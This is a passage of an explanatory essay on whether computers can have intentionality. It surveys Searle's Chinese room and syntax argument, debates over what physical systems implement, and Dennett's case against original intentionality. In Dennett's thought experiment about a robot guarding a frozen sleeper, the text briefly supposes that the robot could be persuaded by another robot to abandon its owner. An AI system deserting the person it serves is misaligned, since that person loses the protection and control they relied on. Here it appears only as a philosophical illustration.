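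The mental explanations concerned states such as beliefs and desires, which are about something, so the experiment is more relevant to intentionality than a survey about feelings would be. But a participant may prefer the caption "iCub wants the ball" to one about calibration without believing that the robot has desires, just as a gardener may say the lawn is thirsty. Marchesi and colleagues say that people might treat robots only as if they had mental states. Datteri's *Folk Ontological Stances Towards Robots* (2025) points out that few studies have asked people whether they think a robot's mind really exists. Datteri's *The Attribution of Rationality to Robots* adds that such questionnaires don't establish whether participants regard the robot as rational, which is also part of what Dennett meant by treating something as a believer.

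Similar doubts apply to chatbots. *Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?* (2026) distinguishes believing that a chatbot is conscious from merely saying so, and notes that nobody has systematically investigated whether people who say it believe it. The same distinction applies when someone says that a chatbot "thinks" the shop is open.

Psychologists who study how people perceive minds separate agency, which includes planning and communicating, from experience, which includes pain and hunger. People can attribute a lot of one to a machine and very little of the other. *The Societal Response to Potentially Sentient AI* (2025) reviews the evidence on feeling and reports that people attribute little or no sentience to current AI, in most cases less than they attribute to ants. When an AI in an economic game claimed to be sentient, the claim had only a limited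 effect on what participants believed about it. But someone can think an ant feels more than a chatbot does without thinking it has more beliefs, so these results don't show that people also deny that chatbots have beliefs or intentions.

*Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) surveyed people on about 40 mental capacities from both sides of the distinction, including having intentions, remembering things and feeling tired, after exposing them to different kinds of message about language models. As the title indicates, people's answers depended partly on whether the message presented the models as companions, even though the messages did not change the models. This suggests that when people credit a system with a mind, they are responding partly to how it was introduced.

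People see intentions with very little prompting. In *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) recall a classic experiment by Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel, in which people watched simple shapes moving about and described pursuit, conflict and escape, though nobody thinks the shapes had intentions. Attributions also vary with culture. In a study by Nicolas Spatola and colleagues, participants from East Asia who held animistic beliefs, meaning that they saw spirit or life in non-human things, were more inclined to attribute thought, but not emotion, to robots. Among Western participants, such beliefs went with attributing emotion but not thought.

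Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever argue that language models differ from earlier cases such as ELIZA, because the impression of talking to a speaker soon disappeared in conversation with ELIZA but persists with a language model. Freire and colleagues reply that a model's accuracy can decline in a long conversation, and that even a consistent model might only be producing a stronger version of the same illusion. That is possible, but a longer conversation gives a user more chances to notice the system's mistakes, so an impression that survives it is better evidence than one that lasts a few minutes. How good that evidence is depends on what the user is testing for. If Searle is right, a program could pass every conversational test and still have no intentionality, so no number of conversations could reveal that it was missing.

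Agreement about minds is most reliable when people can find out that they are wrong. If a woman thinks her brother believes the party is on Friday, he can tell her that he thought it was Saturday. A lifetime of such corrections has made people fairly good at judging one another's beliefs. Nobody can independently check a judgement that a robot really believes something, or that it doesn't, so a majority could be wrong, as the aliens were about meat. Surveys can show how people use words such as "understand" and "believe", which would help test Pinker's claim that Searle is only exploring the meaning of a word. But they can't show whether the symbols the man hands back are about a hamburger to anyone but the people outside.

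## Whether syntax can give rise to meaning

Searle did not think his case depended on how people react to the Chinese room. In his 1984 book *Minds, Brains and Science*, he gave a more general argument about programs and meaning that does not use the thought experiment as a premise.

### The argument of 1984

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the core of it in four steps:

1. Programs are purely formal, or syntactic.
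2. Human minds have mental contents, or semantics.
3. Syntax by itself does not constitute semantic content and is not sufficient for it.
4. Therefore, programs by themselves do not constitute minds and are not sufficient for them.

*Can a Machine Think?* (1997) notes that the full version of the argument in the book has four premises and four conclusions. The rest concern what brains cause and largely repeat the five propositions of 1980.

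Hardly anyone in this debate denies that minds have contents. The argument depends mostly on the claim that syntax is not sufficient for semantics, because without it the argument would not rule out a purely formal program having contents too.

Searle supports the claim that syntax alone can't give rise to meaning in two ways, which don't fit together well. Sometimes he cites the Chinese room as evidence, since the man has all the syntax but doesn't know what the symbols mean. But this shows only that the man gets no meaning from the syntax. To show that nothing does, Searle would have to rule out that the whole system or a virtual mind gets meaning from it, so the general argument would be no stronger than the thought experiment.

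At other times Searle treats the room as an illustration of something people can know without it. In *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, he calls the insufficiency of syntax a "simple logical truth". One good reason to agree is that the table of triangles and squares works equally well for adding one and for subtracting one. Logicians also keep syntax and meaning apart when they invent a formal language, choosing the symbols and the rules for combining them and then supplying an interpretation.

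This shows that shapes and rules don't settle what symbols mean, but symbols that a machine handles by shape may still have meaning. Georges Rey wrote in 2002 that symbols in a computation normally do have a semantics, which plays no part in specifying the computation. For example, a clerk who puts a list of patients in alphabetical order looks only at the spelling, but the names still refer to the patients. Searle would answer that they do so because people use them as names. That may be right, but logic alone doesn't establish where meaning comes from. Read as a logical truth, Searle's claim is only that something besides shapes and rules must fix the meaning. Supporters of strong AI can accept this if a running program involves something besides shapes and rules.

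### Recipes and cakes

Many of Searle's critics, including Dennett and Boden, have argued that syntax can give rise to meaning. *Computational Implementation* (2016) describes computational models such as Turing machines as abstract entities, which have no location in space or time and take no part in causal interactions. A computer running a program, by contrast, is a complicated electrical device in which one event causes another.

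Chalmers made the point in 1996 with a parody of Searle's argument:

1. Recipes are syntactic.
2. Syntax is not sufficient for crumbliness.
3. Cakes are crumbly.
4. Therefore, implementing a recipe is not sufficient for making a cake.

The conclusion is false, although each premise looks true. The premise about recipes concerns instructions, whereas the conclusion concerns what happens when somebody carries them out. Searle's argument goes wrong in the same way if its conclusion is about computers running programs. He needs that conclusion, because nobody thinks that a program on a shelf understands Chinese.

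Searle has a reasonable answer to the parody. Cakes are crumbly because of how flour, butter and heat interact, and following the same steps with wet sand would not produce a cake. Unlike a recipe, which names its ingredients, a program doesn't specify the material it runs on, so people can run one using toilet paper and small stones. This fits Searle's view that a program adds no causal powers to those of the machine that runs it.

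Searle also considers the obvious objection that programmers often explain what a computer does by naming the program. They might say, for instance, that pressing a key had a certain effect because the machine was running the text editor vi rather than Emacs. He compares this to explaining that a book opens with a remark about happy families because it is *Anna Karenina*. In his view, such explanations appeal only to the physics of the machine and the intentions of its programmers.

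The comparison with a novel leaves out Dyer's point that loading a program physically changes the machine. The next key pressed has a different effect under vi than it would have had under Emacs, whether or not the programmers are still alive. Searle is right that this effect involves only the powers of the hardware, but strong AI can be understood as the claim that the right causal arrangement of the hardware is enough for a mind.

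In Dennett's 1987 account of their disagreement, Searle holds that if an object can't cause mental phenomena, programming it can't give it that power. Programming here means reorganising which of the object's states lead to which others. Dennett thought that programming "is precisely what could give something a mind".

The 1984 argument is about syntax, so it does not settle this disagreement about causes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that a computer may not need to get from syntax to semantics. If a pale slice of bread stands for 0 and a dark one for 1, a toaster rewrites 0s as 1s, but this raises no puzzle about how it makes toast. If computers have meaningful states, they must get them from causes. Searle can deny that any arrangement of causes would be enough, but he would have to rely on the example of the man in the room, who carries out the program and still doesn't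 understand Chinese.

### Meaning from links between symbols

Some critics reject the claim that syntax can't give rise to meaning. William Rapaport has long argued for "syntactic semantics", the view that a system understands a word by linking it to a concept, which it can represent with more symbols. The link between a word and its meaning is then a link between symbols, whereas people usually think of meaning as a relation between a symbol and something that isn't a symbol. In Rapaport's account, the Chinese word for "hamburger" might link to a symbol for hamburgers, which would link to symbols for meat, bread and restaurants.

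The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a similar example for the wider family of theories that includes conceptual role semantics. A state of a computer might represent kiwis because it is linked to "bird" and "flightless", while "flightless" gets its content from links to "not" and "capable of flight". Ostriches also fit this description, so the computer would need more links to distinguish them from kiwis. Each new link excludes some readings. The two-rule table has two equally good readings partly because it is small, and a second subject that fitted millions of links would be much harder to find.

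But a set of symbols can fit a subject without being about it. Suppose a child draws a map of an imaginary island, and the map happens to match a real island that nobody she knows has heard of. Even if the match is perfect, she hasn't drawn a map of the real island. Rapaport's links could explain how a system keeps its concepts apart and draws sensible conclusions from them, but they don't by themselves explain why the concepts are about kiwis and hamburgers.

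Haugeland argued in 2002 that a processor must in a sense understand the commands in its program, because it carries them out as specified. But this is a very weak sense of "understand", much like the one in which Searle's automatic door understands instructions. Understanding "add" would not give a processor any grasp of what the numbers stand for.

Choi (2026), in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, observes that someone outside the room could ask in Chinese for the sum of any two numbers, such as 7,823 and 4,567. A rule book that listed every sum would be infinitely long, so a finite book that can answer all such questions must contain a method of adding. Choi says that a system with such a method knows arithmetic and has not merely memorised it. He then defines meaning, for subjects like arithmetic, as a selection and ordering of functions that produces correct outputs, and concludes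 that syntax is sufficient for semantics wherever somebody can specify what counts as correct.

A method does differ from a list, and the difference counts against picturing the rule book as a giant phrase book. But Choi's conclusion depends on his definition. The table of triangles and squares is also a method, and its outputs are equally correct for adding one and for subtracting one. Somebody has to say which task the table is for before anyone can call its outputs right or wrong, and Searle thinks every program needs this kind of outside help. Choi leaves the origin of intentionality to a separate treatment of understanding.

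### The wall that runs WordStar

In the 1990s, Searle decided that he had conceded too much. He had assumed that a computer has a syntax and argued that it has no semantics. He now argued that it doesn't have a syntax either, except in relation to the people who use it.

Searle says that to show something is a digital computer, it is enough to find something in it that people could treat as 0s and 1s. Voltages will do, but Block described logic gates made with cats, mice and cheese, and Pylyshyn wrote of pigeons trained to peck as a Turing machine. Functionalists compare this with the way that a carburettor, which mixes air and fuel for an engine, can be made of brass or steel. Searle thinks the comparison fails because a carburettor has to produce a particular physical effect, which limits what it can be made of, while a 0 doesn't have to produce any particular effect.

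Searle concludes that everything is a digital computer under the textbook definition of computation. By that definition, he argues, the wall behind him is running WordStar, an early word-processing program, because some pattern in the movements of its molecules has the same structure as the program. A big enough wall would be running every program, including any that a brain runs.

Preston separates this argument from another that Searle considered more fundamental. Searle admits that a stricter definition of computation, one that required the right causal relations among a program's states, would probably exclude the wall. But he thinks that even then a physical state would count as a computational state only because somebody gave it that role. Explorers might find chair-shaped rocks, he says, but the rocks would function as chairs only if someone used or regarded them as chairs. By this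 reasoning, the claim that the brain is a digital computer doesn't have a clear enough sense to be false.

Searle makes an exception for a person who consciously works through a program, because she really is following its rules and this explains what she does. The man in the Chinese room is therefore carrying out a program whatever anyone else thinks, whereas an office computer does so only relative to its users.

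This later argument creates a problem for the 1984 one. If syntax depends on an observer, then a computer considered in itself is a physical object with causes and effects, as Dennett and Chalmers say, rather than a purely formal thing. Searle can still maintain that these are the wrong causes and effects, but he can't support this by saying that the machine has only syntax.

### What it takes to implement a program

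In 1988, Putnam had published a more detailed argument like the one about the wall. Chalmers (1996) sets out and replies to Putnam's argument in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* A finite-state automaton is an abstract machine with a limited number of states and rules for which state follows which. A very simple one might alternate between states A and B.

Suppose someone watches a rock from 12:00 to 12:07. Signals from its surroundings keep changing it very slightly, so it is never in exactly the same physical state twice. The observer can therefore group its states however she likes. She counts all its states in the first, third, fifth and seventh minutes as A, and those in the other minutes as B. The rock has now gone through the sequence ABABABA, as the automaton would. She could match it to any other automaton of this kind by grouping the states differently.

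Chalmers objects that the rock has only matched one run of the automaton. To implement the automaton, the rock would have to go from A to B reliably, however it got into A, even if a passing cloud had cooled it. The match would also have to cover every rule of the automaton, including those it didn't use during those seven minutes. These requirements are counterfactual, meaning that they concern what would have happened in other circumstances. A reader who uses the table of triangles and squares meets them, because she would have reached the right answer from any other row that contained a triangle.

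To run WordStar, a system must respond correctly whichever key a typist presses, and the wall doesn't. If a typist who pressed K in WordStar had pressed M instead, an M would have appeared on the screen. Perhaps some pattern in the wall matches what happened when she pressed K, but there is no reason to think its molecules would have moved differently if she had pressed M. Block and Haugeland gave similar replies in 2002. Haugeland added that symbols require processes that write and read them, so a pattern that somebody picks out afterwards doesn't count.

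Chalmers found that requiring an object to satisfy counterfactuals still lets too many objects count as implementing a program. Almost any object with a reliable clock and a part that stays where someone sets it will implement every automaton that takes no input. If the automaton takes input, an object with the right outputs can still qualify by keeping a record of everything it has received. A device that records its inputs and always prints 0 would then count as running a program that tests whether numbers are prime and prints 0 in either case.

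Chalmers therefore turned to automata whose states consist of many separate parts, with rules for how each part depends on the others. An object implements one of these only if distinct regions of it correspond to the parts and affect one another in the required ways. Very few objects do this for a complicated automaton. Those that still falsely qualify as implementations have to keep growing. With three parts, such an object would be about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times its original size after 100 steps. Chalmers thinks a perfect account would exclude these objects too, but admits he doesn't have one.

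Not everyone accepts that counterfactuals should matter. In *Counterfactuals Cannot Count*, Bishop (2002) defends only the weaker claim that any object open to outside influences matches a single run of a program on a given input, and uses it to argue that computation can't explain conscious experience. Maudlin raised a related worry in 1989. Blocking an unused connection in a brain would change what the brain would do in some other situation, but it is hard to believe that this could change what the person is experiencing now.

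This problem is less serious for intentionality than for consciousness. A woman who believes that the ice is thin would refuse if someone suggested skating on it, and would warn a child who ran towards it. She may never be in either situation, but what she would do in them is a large part of what makes it true that she believes this. A video recording of her day shows everything she did, but it has no beliefs because it would not respond differently if the situation changed.

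### One circuit with two readings

Chalmers's conditions exclude the wall, but they don't always determine a single computation that a system implements. In *Computation, implementation, cognition*, Shagrir describes a device whose two inputs and one output range from 0 to 10 volts. If both inputs are above 5 volts, the output is also above 5. If both are below 2.5, the output is also below 2.5. Otherwise, the output is between 2.5 and 5.

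An AND gate gives 1 only when both its inputs are 1, and an OR gate gives 1 when at least one is. The table shows what the device does, where "low" means below 2.5 volts, "middle" means from 2.5 to 5, and "high" means above 5. The order of the inputs makes no difference.

| Inputs | Output | Only high counts as 1 | Middle and high count as 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low, low | Low | 0, 0 → 0 | 0, 0 → 0 |
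| Low, middle | Middle | 0, 0 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 |
| Low, high | Middle | 0, 1 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 |
| Middle, middle | Middle | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| Middle, high | Middle | 0, 1 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| High, high | High | 1, 1 → 1 | 1, 1 → 1 |

The device is an AND gate if only a high voltage counts as 1, and an OR gate if a middle voltage counts as 1 too. Both readings hold reliably for every possible input, so unlike the reading of the wall, neither depends on picking out a pattern after the event.

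Not every reading fits the device, though. Suppose someone decides that only a middle voltage counts as 1. Two low inputs would then count as 0 and 0, with an output of 0. A low and a high input would also count as 0 and 0, but with an output of 1. The same inputs would give different outputs, so on this reading the device isn't a logic gate. An observer can choose only among the readings that its physical behavior already supports.

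Shagrir shows that engineers could build large machines that carry out two different computations at once. He combines a device that is an AND gate on one reading and an OR gate on the other with a device that is an AND gate on both. A chain of four devices, alternating between the two kinds, carries out AND four times in a row on one reading, and AND, OR, AND, OR on the other. The same method works for computations of any size. If running the right program is enough for a mind, such a machine might have two minds, or two copies of one mind in different states, one of which sees a red ball where the other sees a blue one.

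Chalmers had already accepted that one lump of matter might have more than one mind, for example when a powerful computer runs two programs. In another paper, Shagrir argues that this makes it less plausible that computation is enough for a mind. The result is strange, but it falls well short of Searle's conclusion. Shagrir agrees that rocks don't implement complicated automata, and he doesn't claim that ordinary machines have two equally complicated readings.

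So more than one answer to which computation a machine is carrying out can be correct, and people may choose the one that suits their purposes, though most answers are still wrong. It is much less certain what the computation is about. Chalmers's conditions would establish that a machine really follows the two-rule table, but not whether it was adding or subtracting. His reply therefore defends strong AI against the charge that it makes no sense, but does not affect the claim that syntax is not sufficient for semantics.

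### Mapmakers and transistors

Alexander Lerchner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, revived the argument about observers in *The Abstraction Fallacy* (2026). He states that the paper does not reflect his employer's views, according to PPC Land's *Google DeepMind researcher argues AI can never be conscious* (2026). Lerchner argues that physical processes are continuous and do not come divided into symbols, and that an agent with experiences has to divide them into a finite set of meaningful states, as a mapmaker decides what to mark on a map. He concludes that computation can't produce experience because there is no computation until someone with experiences describes it.

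Ma and Kanai (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism*, discuss an example from Lerchner in which the same sequence of voltages could stand for Beethoven's Fifth Symphony or stock-market prices. They agree that nothing in the voltages favours either reading, but they distinguish interpreting a computation from implementing one. Engineers call a certain voltage "1" by convention, but the name doesn't affect whether that voltage switches a transistor or what the transistor then does to the rest of the circuit. A single sequence of voltages may fit many descriptions, but most of these don't also fit all the other sequences the circuit would have gone through if its inputs had been changed.

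Bishop and Nasuto (2026), in *From Maps to Metabolism*, side with Lerchner. They reply to philosophers who treat computation as a real property of physical mechanisms, arguing that someone still has to decide which states to distinguish and where the system ends, and that the physical facts alone don't settle this. In Shagrir's device, for example, an engineer has to decide where to put the threshold.

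Every science requires such decisions, however, and having to choose a description doesn't show that the thing described depends on the choice. Ma and Kanai point out that a heart both pumps blood and releases hormones, and that physiologists didn't create either fact by choosing to study it. Similarly, the device has three distinguishable voltage levels, and its AND and OR readings are both accurate but incomplete.

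Bishop and Nasuto's stronger point is that a physical mechanism doesn't supply a standard of correctness for its own states. Suppose Shagrir's device receives two high voltages and outputs a low one. Physics can explain why this happened, but not whether an AND gate has failed or some other device has worked correctly. The device's engineer can tell because she knows what she built it to do. Ma and Kanai leave open whether a system's purpose or its relations to its surroundings also help determine what it computes. A state that is about something must be capable of being wrong about it, so a computer with original intentionality would need a standard of correctness that didn't come from its engineers.

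## Whether any intentionality is original

Searle thinks the standards for whether a computer is correct always come from people. In 1980 he wrote that any intentionality a computer appears to have is in the minds of those who program it, use it, send in its input and interpret its output. By contrast, he thinks a thirsty woman's desire is about water however anyone interprets it. Dennett agrees that a computer's intentionality is derived, but argues that human intentionality is too, so people and computers don't differ in the way Searle claims.

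### What programmers and users supply

Searle's claim about computers extends his account of speech. *Symbols, Computation, and Intentionality* (Horst, 1996) illustrates that account with an assertion about Lincoln. The speaker has a belief about Lincoln and intends her sounds to express it. The belief supplies the content, and the intention attaches that content to the sounds. With symbols in a computer, the designer, programmer or user takes the speaker's place. Kenneth Sayre argued similarly in 1986 that to say what a symbol in a computer's memory means is to describe how people use the machine, and that computers considered by themselves have no intentionality.

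Horst separates several ways in which people can give a mark meaning. Suppose a cat walks across a keyboard and types "gift". By convention, the word means a present in English and poison in German, though the cat meant neither. The cat's owner may read it either way, and anyone could invent a code in which it means something else. So a mark can have a meaning by convention, or to a reader, even if its author had nothing in mind. When a chatbot prints a sentence about Paris, the dispute is over whether anything in the machine was about Paris before the user read the sentence. Nobody doubts that the sentence has a meaning in English or that the user understands it.

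*Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* (2026) applies Searle's distinction to language models and gives a thermometer as an example of derived intentionality. Its reading seems to be about the temperature, but only because designers and users interpret it that way. This is partly right. The liquid would rise on a warm day even if nobody had marked a scale on the glass, so its connection with temperature doesn't depend on people. But people do supply the scale, and a purpose by which a reading can be wrong. A thermometer that shows 20 degrees in a freezing room is wrong only because somebody wanted it to show the temperature.

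### Consciousness as the source

Searle still has to explain why human thoughts don't also need someone else to give them meaning. In 1980 he referred to the brain's causal powers but didn't say what they were. His later answer, in *The Rediscovery of the Mind*, involves consciousness.

Searle starts from the fact that people always think of a thing in a particular way. A man who has never heard of H2O can want a glass of water without wanting a glass of H2O, though they are the same stuff. Searle argues that neither the man's behaviour nor the firing of his neurons, described in biological terms, can fully determine which way he is thinking of it. When the desire is conscious, the man's own point of view determines this. Searle says an unconscious desire can be a desire for water only because it is the kind of state that could become conscious. The sleeper's belief about Berlin counts as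 mental because it is also that kind of state. Searle regards processes that could never become conscious, such as the early stages of vision, as brain activity with no mental content.

If this is right, a machine that could never be conscious could not have beliefs, because its states would be like those early stages of vision rather than the sleeper's belief. But the argument infers too quickly that consciousness can settle what behaviour can't. The man's behaviour gives some indication of how he thinks of water, since he would reach for a bottle labelled "water" but not a flask labelled "H2O". Searle can answer that behaviour always fits more than one description, but so does much of what passes through a person's mind. A mental image of a clear liquid in a glass fits water, H2O and gin equally well. Something has to make it an image of water, and its being conscious doesn't obviously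 do so.

Searle requires only that a state could become conscious, but in 2013 Terry Horgan made the stronger claim that original intentionality requires states with phenomenal character, meaning that there is something it is like to be in them. He also holds that this character is itself directed at things. When a woman sees a red ball on the grass, for example, part of what her experience is like is that a ball seems to be over there. Horgan thinks this is the real lesson of the Chinese room. Philosophers who hold such a view have to explain beliefs that nobody is experiencing at the moment, and they usually appeal to the conscious thoughts those beliefs would produce.

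Neither view shows that computers lack original intentionality without a separate argument that they lack consciousness. Dennett would reject both views because he thinks that even conscious human thoughts lack the kind of content that Searle and Horgan want to explain.

### A vending machine in Panama

Dennett and Haugeland describe an American drinks machine that goes into a certain physical state when someone puts in a quarter, and accepts the coin. It also does this for some worthless metal discs, or slugs, and people then say that it has made a mistake. It is a mistake only because the people who designed, built and own the machine wanted it to detect quarters. A disc of the right size and weight puts the machine into that state by the same physical laws as a quarter does.

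Now someone moves the machine to Panama. Panama's quarter-balboas from 1966 to 1984 have different designs from American quarters, but the machine can't tell the coins apart because mints in the United States struck both from the same stock. The move changes which of the machine's responses count as mistakes, even though nothing inside it has changed.

| Object in the slot | Machine in the United States | Machine in Panama |
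|---|---|---|
| US quarter | Correct acceptance | Mistake |
| Quarter-balboa | Mistake | Correct acceptance |
| Slug of the right size and weight | Mistake | Mistake |

Dennett asks when the meaning of the machine's state changes. If the holder of the Panamanian drinks franchise chose the machine because it would accept quarter-balboas, the first one it accepts is a success. If the machine reached Panama by accident, its first acceptance means nothing until somebody sees a use for the machine. Someone might object that after ten years of American service it is still "really" detecting quarters. Dennett imagines adding a counter that has reached 1,435,792 and continues from there in Panama, and asks whether this would make any difference. He thinks people may say whatever they find convenient, because there is no deeper fact about what the machine's state means.

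Searle can accept all of this, and so could Fodor. When Dennett raised the example in a discussion of Fodor's work, Fodor dismissed it as irrelevant because he thought Searle was right about artefacts like that. The example threatens their view only when Dennett applies it to people. He imagines a man called Jones, who is taken without his knowledge to a planet where the animals that look like horses belong to another species. Jones looks out of the window and thinks he sees a horse. Fodor and Searle think there is a fact about whether Jones has a false belief about a horse or a true one about the local animal, even if nobody can find out which. Dennett thinks Jones is a more complicated vending machine, and that the same rules of interpretation apply to both.

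The move to Panama shows that what a state is about can depend on things outside the machine. This is a problem for anyone who takes "intrinsic" to mean that content depends only on what is inside the thinker. But something can depend on its surroundings without depending on an interpreter. A woman becomes an aunt when her sister has a baby, even if nothing inside her changes and nobody notices. Hilary Putnam and Tyler Burge both argued that the content of thoughts depends on a thinker's surroundings in a similar way, and Dennett counts both among his opponents. To establish that Jones's belief is derived, Dennett has to show that it depends on somebody's purposes, as the machine's state does, and not just on which animals are nearby.

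### A robot that guards a sleeper

Dennett's second case is about purposes. Suppose someone wants to see the twenty-fifth century and can do so only by sleeping in a refrigerated capsule until 2401. The capsule will need power and protection for more than 400 years. She could install it in a well-chosen spot, like a plant, but then it couldn't escape if someone decided to build a road there. So she builds a large robot that moves about like an animal, carrying the capsule.

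She can't give the robot instructions once she is asleep, so it has to find energy, anticipate dangers and make its own plans. Other sleepers may have robots too, and hers would have to compete with some and form alliances with others. It sets itself subsidiary goals, some of which take a century, and it monitors and reports on its own internal states. Another robot might even persuade it to give up protecting the sleeper for some other cause.

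On the view Dennett attributes to Fodor and Searle, the robot still only behaves as if it planned and decided, because its sole purpose is the one its owner gave it. Dennett expects readers to find this view hard to maintain about a machine that defends its opinions and can abandon its owner. The story is persuasive, but it describes the robot in terms that are themselves in dispute. Dennett puts words such as "know", "recognize" and "plan" in quotation marks, but a reader who forgets the marks has already assumed that the robot has a mind.

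Dennett's opponents also probably don't all hold the view he attributes to them. Fodor's remark was about simple devices, and in his reply to Searle he had allowed that a computer with the right causal connections to the world might have beliefs. Fred Dretske, who sided with Searle about the computers of the 1980s, told Dennett that an artefact could acquire original intentionality by learning, though it couldn't have any when it was first made. The sleeper's robot has cameras, motors and centuries of experience, so a philosopher can believe in original intentionality and still attribute it to the robot.

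### From the robot to natural selection

Dennett's next step is aimed at anyone who denies that the robot has original intentionality. It runs as follows:

1. The robot's intentionality is derived, because its designer built it to serve her own survival.
2. Natural selection designed human beings, and their bodies serve the survival of their genes.
3. Therefore, human intentionality is derived too.

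The second premise comes from the biologist Richard Dawkins, who described organisms as survival machines for genes. Like the robot, people can pursue goals that conflict with the purpose for which they exist, as many do when they decide not to have children.

Dennett acknowledges that the robot's designer thought about what she wanted, whereas genes can't think and natural selection has no foresight. If people's thoughts get their content from the "interests" of genes, something literal seems to depend on a metaphor. Dennett answers that natural selection can favour a feature for one reason rather than another without representing the reason. Hearts survived because they circulated blood, not because of their rhythm. A newly hatched cuckoo pushes the other eggs out of the nest for a good reason, though the chick has no idea what it is. Dennett concludes that if any intentionality is original,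 meaning that it comes from no further source, it is that of natural selection.

However, this answer makes human minds and computers less alike. Hearts survived because they pumped blood, and this was true before anyone existed to interpret it. If a similar historical fact gives a human thought its content, no mind had to supply that content, whereas Searle's objection was that computers get theirs from minds. *Symmetry between the intentionality of minds and machines?* (2006) also questions whether it is biologically plausible to call human intentionality derived, as Dennett does.

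The sources also lack the content that people are supposed to have derived from them. John Haugeland, who wrote with Dennett but disagreed with him on this point, defined intentionality as derived when it comes from something else with the same content. A photocopy of a photograph of Paris is a picture of Paris because the photograph is one. Nothing in the history of genes was about Paris, so a woman's belief that Paris is crowded can't have got its content from them. By this definition, her belief's intentionality is original unless it came from somebody else's thought about Paris.

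This definition defends human intentionality, but it doesn't help Searle with the robot. Suppose that in 2350 the robot finds a power station that nobody had imagined when its owner fell asleep. If the robot has any states about the station, their content didn't come from her, because she had no thoughts about it. The definition puts people and the robot on the same footing, as Dennett wanted, but by counting the intentionality of both as original.

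### Meanings with no exact answer

Dennett also believes that if humans are products of natural selection, there may often be no exact answer to what they mean. He describes a tribe whose members call the explosive gas in their marshes "glug". So far, all of it has been methane. A visitor shows them acetylene, a related gas, and they call that glug too. Putnam would say there is a fact about whether they are mistaken. Dennett sees nothing that could settle the question. If the visitor taught them chemistry, they would have to choose a meaning for the word, but that choice would not show what they had meant all along.

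Dennett says the same about purposes in biology. The panda's "thumb" is an enlarged wrist bone that pandas use to strip bamboo. Dennett thinks it is no more really a wrist bone than a thumb, because there is no document stating what the products of natural selection are for. Many people resist applying this to their own thoughts because they feel they know directly what they mean. Saul Kripke, for example, thought it bizarre to suggest that he had no direct access to the fact that he meant addition by "plus".

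The tribe's case is convincing, but it shows less than Dennett needs. The tribe's word may be indeterminate between methane and a wider class of gases, but it is certainly not about horses. Partly indeterminate content can still be original, just as a cloud has no exact boundary but isn't imaginary. Jeongdam Choi (2025), in *Can Natural Teleology Ground Logic?*, likewise argues that indeterminacy doesn't by itself undermine original intentionality. Jonathan Bennett, broadly sympathetic to Dennett, thinks Dennett didn't need the point at all. His *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* says that the indeterminacy of thought has almost nothing to do with Dennett's serious interests and that Dennett makes unnecessary opponents by insisting on it.

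### Two meanings of "derived"

Part of the trouble is that "derived" has two meanings, which Horst separates. In the first, causal sense, a symbol's meaning is derived if something else had the same meaning and this helped cause the symbol to have it. Thoughts and symbols then have meaning in the same sense, just as a kettle and the water in it can both be hot although the heat came from the kettle.

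In the second sense, the word describes what people are saying when they call a symbol meaningful. Horst borrows an example from Aristotle. People and foods can both be called healthy, but calling a food healthy means that it contributes to the health of whoever eats it. Similarly, calling a symbol meaningful might just be a way of saying something about the people who use it. Its meaning would then depend conceptually on theirs.

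If Searle has the causal sense in mind, his argument against computers is incomplete. The sentences, road signs and computer symbols that people know about got their meaning from minds, but this doesn't show that every symbol must. Fodor could agree with Searle about these and still hold that symbols in the brain get their meaning in another way, that beliefs get theirs from those symbols, and that words get theirs from beliefs. Horst thinks this leaves Fodor with a burden of proof, since nobody has seen a symbol acquire meaning without an interpreter. He sees theories of mental content as attempts to meet that burden.

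The causal sense also lets Dennett challenge Searle. Since Searle allows that one thing can pass its meaning on to another, Dennett can ask why beliefs couldn't in turn get their meaning from genes. Horst suspects that most readers will find it absurd to say that genes mean anything, but points out that the causal sense alone doesn't explain why it is absurd.

The conceptual sense is more damaging to the idea that the mind is a computer. If a symbol's meaning consists in somebody's interpreting it, then meaningful symbols in the brain can't explain thoughts. The symbols would need an interpreter, whose own thoughts would need more symbols. But this argument is about symbols in the ordinary sense, such as words. A defender of computer intentionality could drop the word "symbol" and claim only that some states inside a machine are about things, as some states inside a brain are.

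### Four claims in search of an argument

Ken Aizawa and Fred Adams defend the distinction between original and derived content. In *Defending Non-Derived Content* (2006), they examine Dennett's "The Myth of Original Intentionality", which also contains a version of the robot story, and find four claims in it:

1. People have no original intentionality.
2. People have only derived intentionality.
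3. Original and derived intentionality do not differ.
4. Nothing has original intentionality.

Aizawa and Adams argue that Dennett establishes none of these claims for the contents of thoughts. The second and third claims are also hard to reconcile, because the second is about which kind of intentionality people have and so relies on the distinction that the third denies. Dennett might reply that he borrows the distinction from his opponents only to show that it leads to trouble. But Aizawa and Adams quote him as saying outright that human intentionality "is derived from the intentionality of natural selection", which goes beyond showing a problem for Searle.

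Adams put their main objection briefly in a comment on the philosophy blog post *The Original/Derived Distinction in Criticisms of EMH* (2009). He accuses Dennett of blurring causal and semantic derivation. Some causal process must have produced the first mind on Earth, so its contents had causes, but they would be semantically derived only if an earlier mind had imposed them, and there was none. The same reasoning applies if thoughts got their meaning from language. Aizawa and Adams reply that if animal calls came to mean things before there were any thoughts for them to express, the calls would have underived content.

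Adams does not use the distinction to exclude machines. He says that a mind built out of a machine would need symbols that mean something to the machine, and not only to its programmers, because of the machine's own interactions with its environment. The man in the Chinese room has symbols that mean something only to other people.

In *The holy grail of cognitivism*, Menary (2010) notes that Adams and Aizawa concede that derived and underived representations can have exactly the same content and differ only in how they got it. He concludes that the difference is unimportant for cognition. He also complains that they have no theory of what determines content, which is a fair complaint, since without one nobody can check whether a particular machine has underived content. But how a representation got its content can matter even when the content is the same. Two women may both believe that a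 party ended in a fight, one because she was there and the other because a friend told her, but only the first remembers the fight.

### Mistakes by a creature's own standard

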